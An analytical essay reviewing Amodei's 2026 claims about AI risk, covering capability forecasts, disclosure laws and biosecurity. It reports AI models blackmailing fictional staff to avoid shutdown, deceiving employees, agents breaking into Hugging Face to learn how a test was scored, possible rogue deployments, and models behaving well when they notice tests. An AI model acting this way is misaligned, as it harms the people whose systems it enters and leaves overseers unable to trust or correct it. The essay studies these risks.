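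Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power of AI and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, they ask whether clinical trials could become faster and still be safe, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. A determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while a defender of the status quo answers that trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs, and tends to stop there. Kapoor and colleagues approach the dangers of AI similarly. They see making models behave well as only one defence among many, and they think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm when something goes wrong.

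The chart shows an assumption that Amodei shares with MIRI and that is often overlooked in the quarrel over doomerism. It doesn't fit him perfectly, because he grants in a footnote that many of AI's effects on society may arrive a few years later than the technology. He treats this delay as a modest correction to the timetable, while Kapoor and colleagues think the timetable is determined by how fast people and organisations change.

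Which view is right may depend on the danger. Bottlenecks slow only what has to pass through them. Hospitals can't use a drug until regulators approve it, and a cautious employer can take years to reorganise around AI. But an AI system that had escaped its developers' control would not wait for approval, and slow-moving institutions might take a long time to stop it. Bottlenecks would still help if the system needed factories, money or human helpers to do much.

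Kapoor and colleagues also question how soon AI will do AI research on its own, which matters a great deal to both Amodei and Greenblatt. They think AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and that the gap between its performance on these and on long, open-ended tasks is growing. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and if a model passes, they will lose one of their reasons for expecting gradual change.

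## The claim that 2026 is closer to real danger than 2023

Amodei writes that AI kept advancing while politicians were losing interest in its risks, and that humanity is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He makes the claim in passing, while complaining about the backlash, but much of the essay depends on it. If it is false, politicians had good reason to turn to AI's opportunities.

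The claim compares two dates without giving a probability, so it would fit a rise in the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% or from 20% to 40%. Amodei also never defines "danger". On one reading the claim is trivially true, because any future event is three years closer in 2026 than it was in 2023. It is informative only if the remaining time has shrunk by more than three years or the yearly risk has risen. Closer danger also isn't necessarily more likely, since AI that could do enormous harm might arrive sooner than people expected while better safeguards make the harm less likely.

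One can check the claim by splitting it into four parts: what AI systems can do, how they misbehave, how much they help attackers, and how good the defences are.

### The evidence in January

Amodei's most precise evidence about capability is in a footnote. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had recently estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. The exact figure was 4 hours and 50 minutes, which one of METR's researchers discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

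METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has the AI model try each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time *t* that a human needs. One can write the curve as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

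where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that *h* is four hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only one hour.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a human would. The human used for comparison is more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project. The 50% success rate is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

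METR estimated that, over the long run, horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, a model released three years before Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about eight minutes. Even if the measurements are off by a factor of two or three, capability rose greatly.

Amodei also reports that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, and that some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to it. Three years earlier, he says, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Greenblatt points out that this describes AI four years before the essay. GPT-3.5 was already available three years before it, and GPT-4 came out soon afterwards. Both could write some code and solve a good share of elementary maths problems. The mistake matters a little here because understating what AI could do in 2023 makes the progress since then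 look larger. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June, makes the same comparison over "only four years".

His evidence on misbehaviour comes mostly from experiments. Besides the cheating and test-awareness described above, Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees after researchers gave it training data suggesting that the company was evil. When researchers told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same. These results show that bad behaviour existed by 2025, but they are weak evidence that it had become more common since 2023. Researchers were looking much harder by then, and weaker models can't carry out a plan such as blackmail. However, models had clearly become more able to misbehave effectively.

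Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. This is a relative increase, and he doesn't give the starting likelihood. Tripling a chance of one in a thousand, for example, makes it three in a thousand. The evidence on hacking is better because it concerns real events. Attackers had already used AI to lead cyberattacks, including large attacks and state-sponsored espionage.

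Defences had improved too. Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate model that blocks outputs related to biological weapons, and two American states had passed disclosure laws. Amodei describes these measures at length, but he never weighs them against the new dangers when he says 2026 is closer to danger than 2023. His January evidence therefore strongly supports the claim about capability and fairly strongly supports the claim about attackers, but it doesn't establish that overall risk had grown.

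### How far does the trend reach?

Amodei then makes the much bolder claim that, if the exponential continues, AI will surpass humans at "essentially everything", and that this point "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away. METR's time horizons are the easiest way to test this.

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. Going from a four-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, since 2⁹ is 512.

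| Length of task | Doublings from four hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 38 months | 22 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.0 | 63 months | 36 months |

Starting from METR's exact figure instead of four hours saves only a month or two. The doubling time matters far more, and it has been getting shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, nine doublings would take about 38 months, or 31 to 47 months across the confidence interval.

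"A few years" is a reasonable estimate for year-long software tasks, but "cannot possibly" is wrong. Greenblatt calls the sentence "solidly wrong". His simple extrapolation puts AI five years away from doing year-long software tasks with 80% reliability, and he notes that such an AI might still be worse than the best human engineers. AI is also better at software than at most things, so "essentially everything" should take longer. Greenblatt still thinks there is about a 25% chance of powerful AI within three years and 50% within eight.

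The trend could also speed up or slow down. Amodei thinks a simple extrapolation underestimates the pace, because AI now helps to build its successors. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, nine doublings that began at four months would take about 25 months instead of 36. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when the trend had reached about tenfold growth a year, instead predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error makes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. Companies can multiply this spending quickly while it is a small part of their budgets, but not once it is a large one.

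The past trend also calls for caution on statistical grounds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate measured while models were improving within that easier range would overstate later growth.

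Errors in the human timings have a limited effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the work-year forecast by five to eight months.

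The bigger problem is that the newest models are becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also distorts the results on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

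METR published a revised test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities have become harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did much worse where no program could check the answer. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

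In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says he thinks the usual extrapolations are badly misleading about real work. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs inside those companies. Extending METR's trend to the best models of 1 September gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

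This gap is probably real, though it may be smaller than Naam thinks. METR says that models do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But Naam's long horizons are projections from another index, not METR's measurements, and he has almost no data from Anthropic. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil, which makes 80% reliability hard to reach at any length. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or another 20 months at four months each.

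### Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face

In January, Amodei ranked cyberattacks below biological weapons because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. But the danger first became obvious in hacking. In June, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that models like it could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He now considered the risks "clearly here" and thought that biological risks might soon follow, with serious autonomy risks perhaps not far behind.

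Amodei was describing his own company's product, so his description is weak evidence by itself. The ability to find weaknesses also helps defenders, who can repair them. The danger of such a model depends largely on who gets to use it first and how quickly others can repair the weaknesses it finds.

The Hugging Face incident is more directly relevant to autonomy risks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together, and published its findings in August. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

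METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human knowing.

Two objections to the January evidence do not apply to the break-in. Hugging Face is a real company, so nobody could dismiss the incident as an artificial scenario with fictional employees. The agents also worked together, whereas some people had hoped that AI systems would keep one another in check. However, the agents apparently broke in to improve their score on a hacking test OpenAI had given them, not to gain control over anyone. Still, they broke into other people's computers because access was useful for an unrelated goal, which is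 a small-scale example of the pessimists' argument about power that Amodei had called vague and conceptual.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei claimed in January that AI was "already substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress, and that it might be one to two years before one generation of AI could build the next by itself. At the time, there was little public evidence of this acceleration. Anthropic made its case in a February risk report, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought readers could learn very little from the report's survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

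The evidence was much better by the autumn. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and a small team spent eleven weeks doing so and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

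The central figure of 1.9 times is quite uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

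METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. That makes Amodei's January claim look somewhat premature, though he was right about the direction. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

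Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason for the redactions if the acceleration is real, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement about one of the most important facts in the debate.

A smaller METR experiment assigned models at random, which rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task,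 and one where success is easy to measure.

The results surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.) Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

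### Famous proofs and mediocre research

In January, Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By the end of November, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also each released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

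Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI can do. AI now clearly meets that part of the definition, although none of these theorems endangers anyone.

AI was much less impressive at open-ended research. Models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that Kapoor and his colleagues had asked AI agents to produce. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The time horizons that Naam reports from inside OpenAI and Google are a matter of minutes at 80% reliability, which also suggests that models struggle with messier work.

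These failures are good evidence that AI can't yet replace a research team. They are less reassuring about danger, because a lot of dangerous work is easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Much AI research is similar, since it is easy to measure whether a new training program runs faster. A company could greatly speed up that part of its work while people still chose the research directions.

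### Have defences kept up?

Outside scrutiny improved most clearly. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026 was far deeper than what outsiders could rely on in January, and the result was partly reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

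The failures were serious, though. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in a test where it had every reason to expect hacking. Containment has to work if models become more capable and their intentions remain uncertain.

On balance, Amodei's claim that 2026 is closer to real danger than 2023 seems right, given the events of 2026. Models became much more capable, misbehaved on a real company's computers and not just in experiments, and became, by Amodei's account, a real risk to cybersecurity. Defences also improved, but there is little sign that they improved as fast. How close the danger is in absolute terms remains unknown, and Greenblatt and Amodei could agree on all these facts and still disagree about the chance of an AI takeover.

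### The one-to-two-year forecast

In January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. In June, he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which moves the window to between June 2027 and June 2028. The January dates are the better test of his forecast, because it could never be proved wrong if the window kept moving.

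By early December 2026, those dates looked more plausible than when Amodei wrote them, at least for AI that can do most AI research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, Amodei's prediction about AI building its successors will have been roughly right. But the extrapolation relies on Anthropic's own data and on the trend continuing through the tasks AI is currently worst at.

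Powerful AI as Amodei defines it is a higher bar, because it has to outdo a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work alone for weeks. A model that proves famous theorems but can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use has only some of the required abilities. If AI research is moving at twice its old speed, the missing abilities could arrive before January 2028. The time horizons and benchmarks in METR's assessment can't show that, because they mainly measure the kind of work that AI already does very well.

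## Company safeguards first, then disclosure laws and targeted rules

The last of Amodei's three rules for discussing AI risk is to "intervene as surgically as possible", which he applies mainly to governments. He calls voluntary safety measures by companies "a no-brainer", but he is more cautious about laws because they also bind sceptics, who may turn out to be right. Laws can also destroy economic value and often backfire, especially when the technology is changing fast. He therefore wants regulation to be as simple as possible and to impose no more burden than necessary. His example of a good rule is export controls on chips, which he says "appear to mostly just work".

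For AI that acts on its own and for biological weapons, this produces a ladder:

1. Companies take precautions voluntarily and press others to follow.
2. Disclosure laws make every frontier developer publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents.
3. Once a risk is specific enough, targeted rules require particular precautions against it.
4. If there is strong evidence of imminent, concrete danger, governments impose much stronger rules.

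In January, Amodei thought the evidence justified voluntary action and disclosure laws. He thought it might soon be time for targeted rules on biological weapons, and saw a "decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted.

Amodei worries that legislators might impose tests that waste a lot of time without making anything safer, which he calls "safety theater". Besides wasting time, such tests would make all safety legislation look silly and provoke a backlash. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it is almost always wise to be surgical, "provided you still do enough to get the job done". Most of the disagreement is about that condition, which a narrow rule fails to meet if it leaves much of the risk in place.

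### What companies should do themselves

Amodei wants companies to train a model's character, study its internal workings, monitor it in use, and publish the problems they find. Anthropic does all of these to some extent.

Anthropic trains character with a method called Constitutional AI. It gives the model a central document of values and principles, called a constitution, to use in every training task, and aims to produce a model that almost always follows it. The latest constitution contains a few flat prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, but it mostly explains principles and the reasons for them, and encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. Amodei compares it to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens as an adult. He prefers to give the model values it can extend to new cases, because nobody can list in advance every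 situation that a model with millions of users will meet.

Amodei's goal for 2026 was that Claude should almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. That is a demanding standard, because if Claude had ten million conversations a day and went wrong in one out of every 100,000, it would go wrong 100 times a day. It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, since people can disagree about what that spirit requires. But the constitution is public, so outsiders can at least criticise it and compare it with what other companies write.

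Interpretability is the science of looking inside a model. Anthropic's researchers can identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude, patterns that correspond to concepts people understand, and can switch some of them on to change its behaviour. They have also traced "circuits", which carry out longer operations such as working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The company now uses these tools to check new models for deception or power-seeking before release. Amodei compares interpretability to opening up a watch that keeps good time but has a worn part. Someone who looks inside may see that it will break next month, which they could not learn from listening to it tick. Mowshowitz thinks interpretability is useful but warns that it could stop working, or make people think they know more than they do.

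Amodei also says companies should monitor their models in live use, by both customers and their own staff, while protecting privacy. They should publish any problems they find so that other companies can look for them in their own models. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model, often hundreds of pages long, and Amodei points out that the company could have spent that effort on gaining a commercial advantage instead.

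That cost is one reason he doesn't think voluntary action is enough. Some companies won't do any of this, and the worst of them can endanger everyone even if others behave perfectly. He says some have shown "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt that they would handle autonomy risks any better. Competition will also make it harder for every company to concentrate on safety. Companies can do the three kinds of work he describes on their own, but to get all of them to do it, he writes, "the only solution is legislation".

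### Anthropic's own rulebook

Anthropic has tried to bind itself through its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. When tests in 2025 suggested that Claude Opus 4 might substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company released it under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3.

Amodei treats Anthropic's experience with the policy as a reason for caution, because the company has found "over and over again" that it is easy to draw lines that seem important beforehand and look silly later. In June he made the point more strongly, writing that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

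In February 2026, a few weeks after the essay, Anthropic released a third version of its policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back more capable models until the required safeguards were in place. The new version dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what rivals did, and relied more on published plans and regular risk reports. It kept some thresholds, including the one for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic said in November it had met.

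One can read this history as support for Amodei's claim that detailed rules written in advance become outdated. But the company also gave up a burdensome promise while its competitors were not bound by it, which is what he fears other companies will do with their safeguards. A voluntary rule gives the public limited protection if the company can rewrite it, even for good reasons.

The lesson about rigidity also leaves room for some kinds of law, because legislators can write a general duty and let an agency update the details. New York has partly done this, and California requires officials to reconsider its definitions every year.

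### The temptation to save 5%

Amodei's best argument for legislation concerns the classifiers that block outputs related to biological weapons. Anthropic has used them since mid-2025 because users can trick any model into ignoring its training. On some models, they account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference (running the model for users). Some other AI companies have classifiers too, but not all do, and Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies drop them to save money.

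Suppose Anthropic and a rival each spend 100 on running their models, and a classifier costs each of them 5. Each company without a classifier creates a risk of an attack that would hurt the whole industry through lawsuits, public anger and emergency bans. Suppose this risk costs *each* company 4 on average. (The 5 is Amodei's figure and the 4 is invented.) A company that drops its classifier saves 5 and loses 4, while its rival loses 4. The table shows Anthropic's result first and its rival's second, relative to both keeping their classifiers.

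| | Rival keeps its classifier | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic keeps its classifier** | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| **Anthropic drops it** | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Anthropic and its rival each gain 1 by dropping their classifier, whatever the other does. But if both drop them, each ends up at −3, when keeping them would have left each at 0. A law that made both keep their classifiers would therefore leave both better off.

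The result depends on the invented number. If *c* is the cost of a classifier and *h* is the harm that one unprotected company does to each company in the industry, then with *n* companies there is a prisoner's dilemma when

$$h < c < nh$$

With two companies and a cost of 5, *h* has to be between 2.5 and 5. Above 5, each company would keep its classifier out of self-interest. Below 2.5, the companies would be better off if *both* dropped theirs, and only the public would lose.

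Amodei calls the situation both a prisoner's dilemma and a "classic negative externalities problem". In a prisoner's dilemma, companies have a reason to welcome a common rule and might even agree on one themselves, whereas if nearly all the harm falls on outsiders, companies have a shared interest in fighting the rule. An attack that killed millions of people would mostly harm people who own no shares in an AI company, so the second description probably fits better. That strengthens the case for a law but makes the industry less likely to ask for one.

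Making classifiers more efficient is a more modest idea that would also help, according to the formula. Amodei says Anthropic will keep working on this, and that companies might share such advances. If the cost in the example fell from 5 to 3, it would be below the 4 that a company loses by dropping its classifier, so the company would no longer be tempted to drop it.

Classifiers aren't perfect, but Amodei says Anthropic's are highly robust. He argues that getting a single dangerous fact out of a model doesn't really defeat them, because they are meant to stop weeks or months of step-by-step help. Mowshowitz thinks people can get around any classifier, but that most bad actors won't if it is difficult and annoying enough. He doesn't consider relying on this difficulty a good long-term solution.

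### What California and New York require

Two disclosure laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, had passed with Anthropic's support when Amodei wrote the essay. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The argument for starting with disclosure is that it builds evidence for later rules without what Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls "freezing a technology" of great economic and scientific importance.

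AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. New York replaced most of an earlier, rather different law with wording close to California's in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

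| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A basic report on each new model, with its intended uses and restrictions | The same |
| Large developers also publish | A safety framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | The same, with the framework "in detail" |
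| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First official summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another schedule. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out the 72-hour deadline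 as a marked departure from California's approach.

Neither law sets a required level of safety for models, but both require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. This qualifies Amodei's complaint that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers. If a large developer commits to a classifier in its framework, it breaks California law by quietly switching the classifier off. It can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also write a vague framework, and has a reason to, because it can be penalized for breaking the commitments it makes.

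### Do smaller companies escape?

In a footnote, Amodei wrongly says that SB 53 and RAISE "do not apply at all" to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm ZwillGen notes that some of SB 53's provisions apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones, which matches the statute's text. A company with no revenue that trains a big enough model must still publish the basic report and meet the deadlines for reporting incidents. It also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, in California, retaliate against protected whistleblowers.

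In January, the footnote also did not match the law New York had enacted. That law defined the developers it covered by their spending on computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The governor and legislative leaders had agreed to replace this with the $500 million test, but the amendment was still pending.

Amodei is nearly right about what matters most to a small company. The safety framework requirement and the state's civil penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Few companies with less revenue will train a model with 10²⁶ operations, though a well-funded start-up could. Training would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Some AI start-ups have raised far more than that before they had much revenue.

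The mistake makes the laws sound more lenient toward small companies than they are. It also understates the laws' value, because they at least partly cover a small company with a very powerful model, which might be one of the more dangerous cases.

### Biology and the case for targeted rules

Biology is Amodei's example of a danger that may already be specific enough for targeted rules. Such rules could require AI companies to use classifiers, or require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen. The essay cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that no federal law required them to screen orders. Amodei supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on AI.

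Screening fits the rule that interventions should be surgical well, because it applies to one industry at one point in the supply chain. It would also be useful even if AI never helped a terrorist, so sceptics about AI have little reason to object.

The United States has taken a partial step. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The policy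 also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the lab. These will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. AI companies that use classifiers face the same problem. For screening, major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term. Until a law passes, a future administration can revise the policy, and the standards institute's work on it depends on funding.

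Even a good law would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. That would be far better than two refusals out of 38. But someone with bad intentions needs only one provider that doesn't check, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it uncertain which providers might let an order through. It also wants legitimate researchers to be able to get genetic material cheaply and easily.

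The November policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. If governments move this slowly on a narrow measure that the industry supports, Amodei's plan to wait for specific evidence before writing targeted rules for AI looks risky, because the rules could come long after the evidence does.

**Other countries.** Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He cites the treaties against such weapons as precedent, but their record is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Still, governments that would cheat to arm themselves may sincerely want to keep the same weapons from terrorists. Trade might achieve more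 than treaties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, whether or not their governments agree on it. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

Amodei also wants physical defences against outbreaks, such as earlier detection, faster vaccines, better protective equipment, and research on cleaning indoor air, for instance with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. He mentions a "resilience market", in which the government promises in advance to pay an agreed price for equipment such as respirators in an emergency. Suppliers can then stockpile equipment without fearing that the government will seize it without compensation.

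Amodei doesn't expect too much from these defences, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccination campaign has to reach many people quickly. But they involve almost no coercion and would also help against natural pandemics, so funding them need not wait for more evidence about AI. Mowshowitz complains that the United States is doing very little of this and has been moving backwards on mRNA vaccines.

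### Can disclosure produce the evidence?

Moving from disclosure laws to targeted rules depends on evidence, which the disclosure laws are supposed to supply. Amodei says the search for evidence has to be honest enough that it could also show a lack of danger. Models that recognise when they are being tested make that harder.

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and that tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to

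$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 5\%$$

Now suppose that dangerous models often notice they are being tested and behave well, so the tests catch only 20% of them. A model that passes then still has about a 17% chance of being dangerous, but the published report would look just as reassuring in both cases. The public would learn very little from good results, though bad ones would still be informative. A government that waits for bad results may therefore act too late.

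Claude can recognise tests, which can make the test results that companies disclose less reliable. The public knows this partly because Anthropic disclosed it. Interpretability could help, because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. The other remedy is to learn from what models do in the real world, which is why the laws require companies to report incidents.

Unfortunately, the definition of an incident is very narrow. Under both laws, a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

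- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
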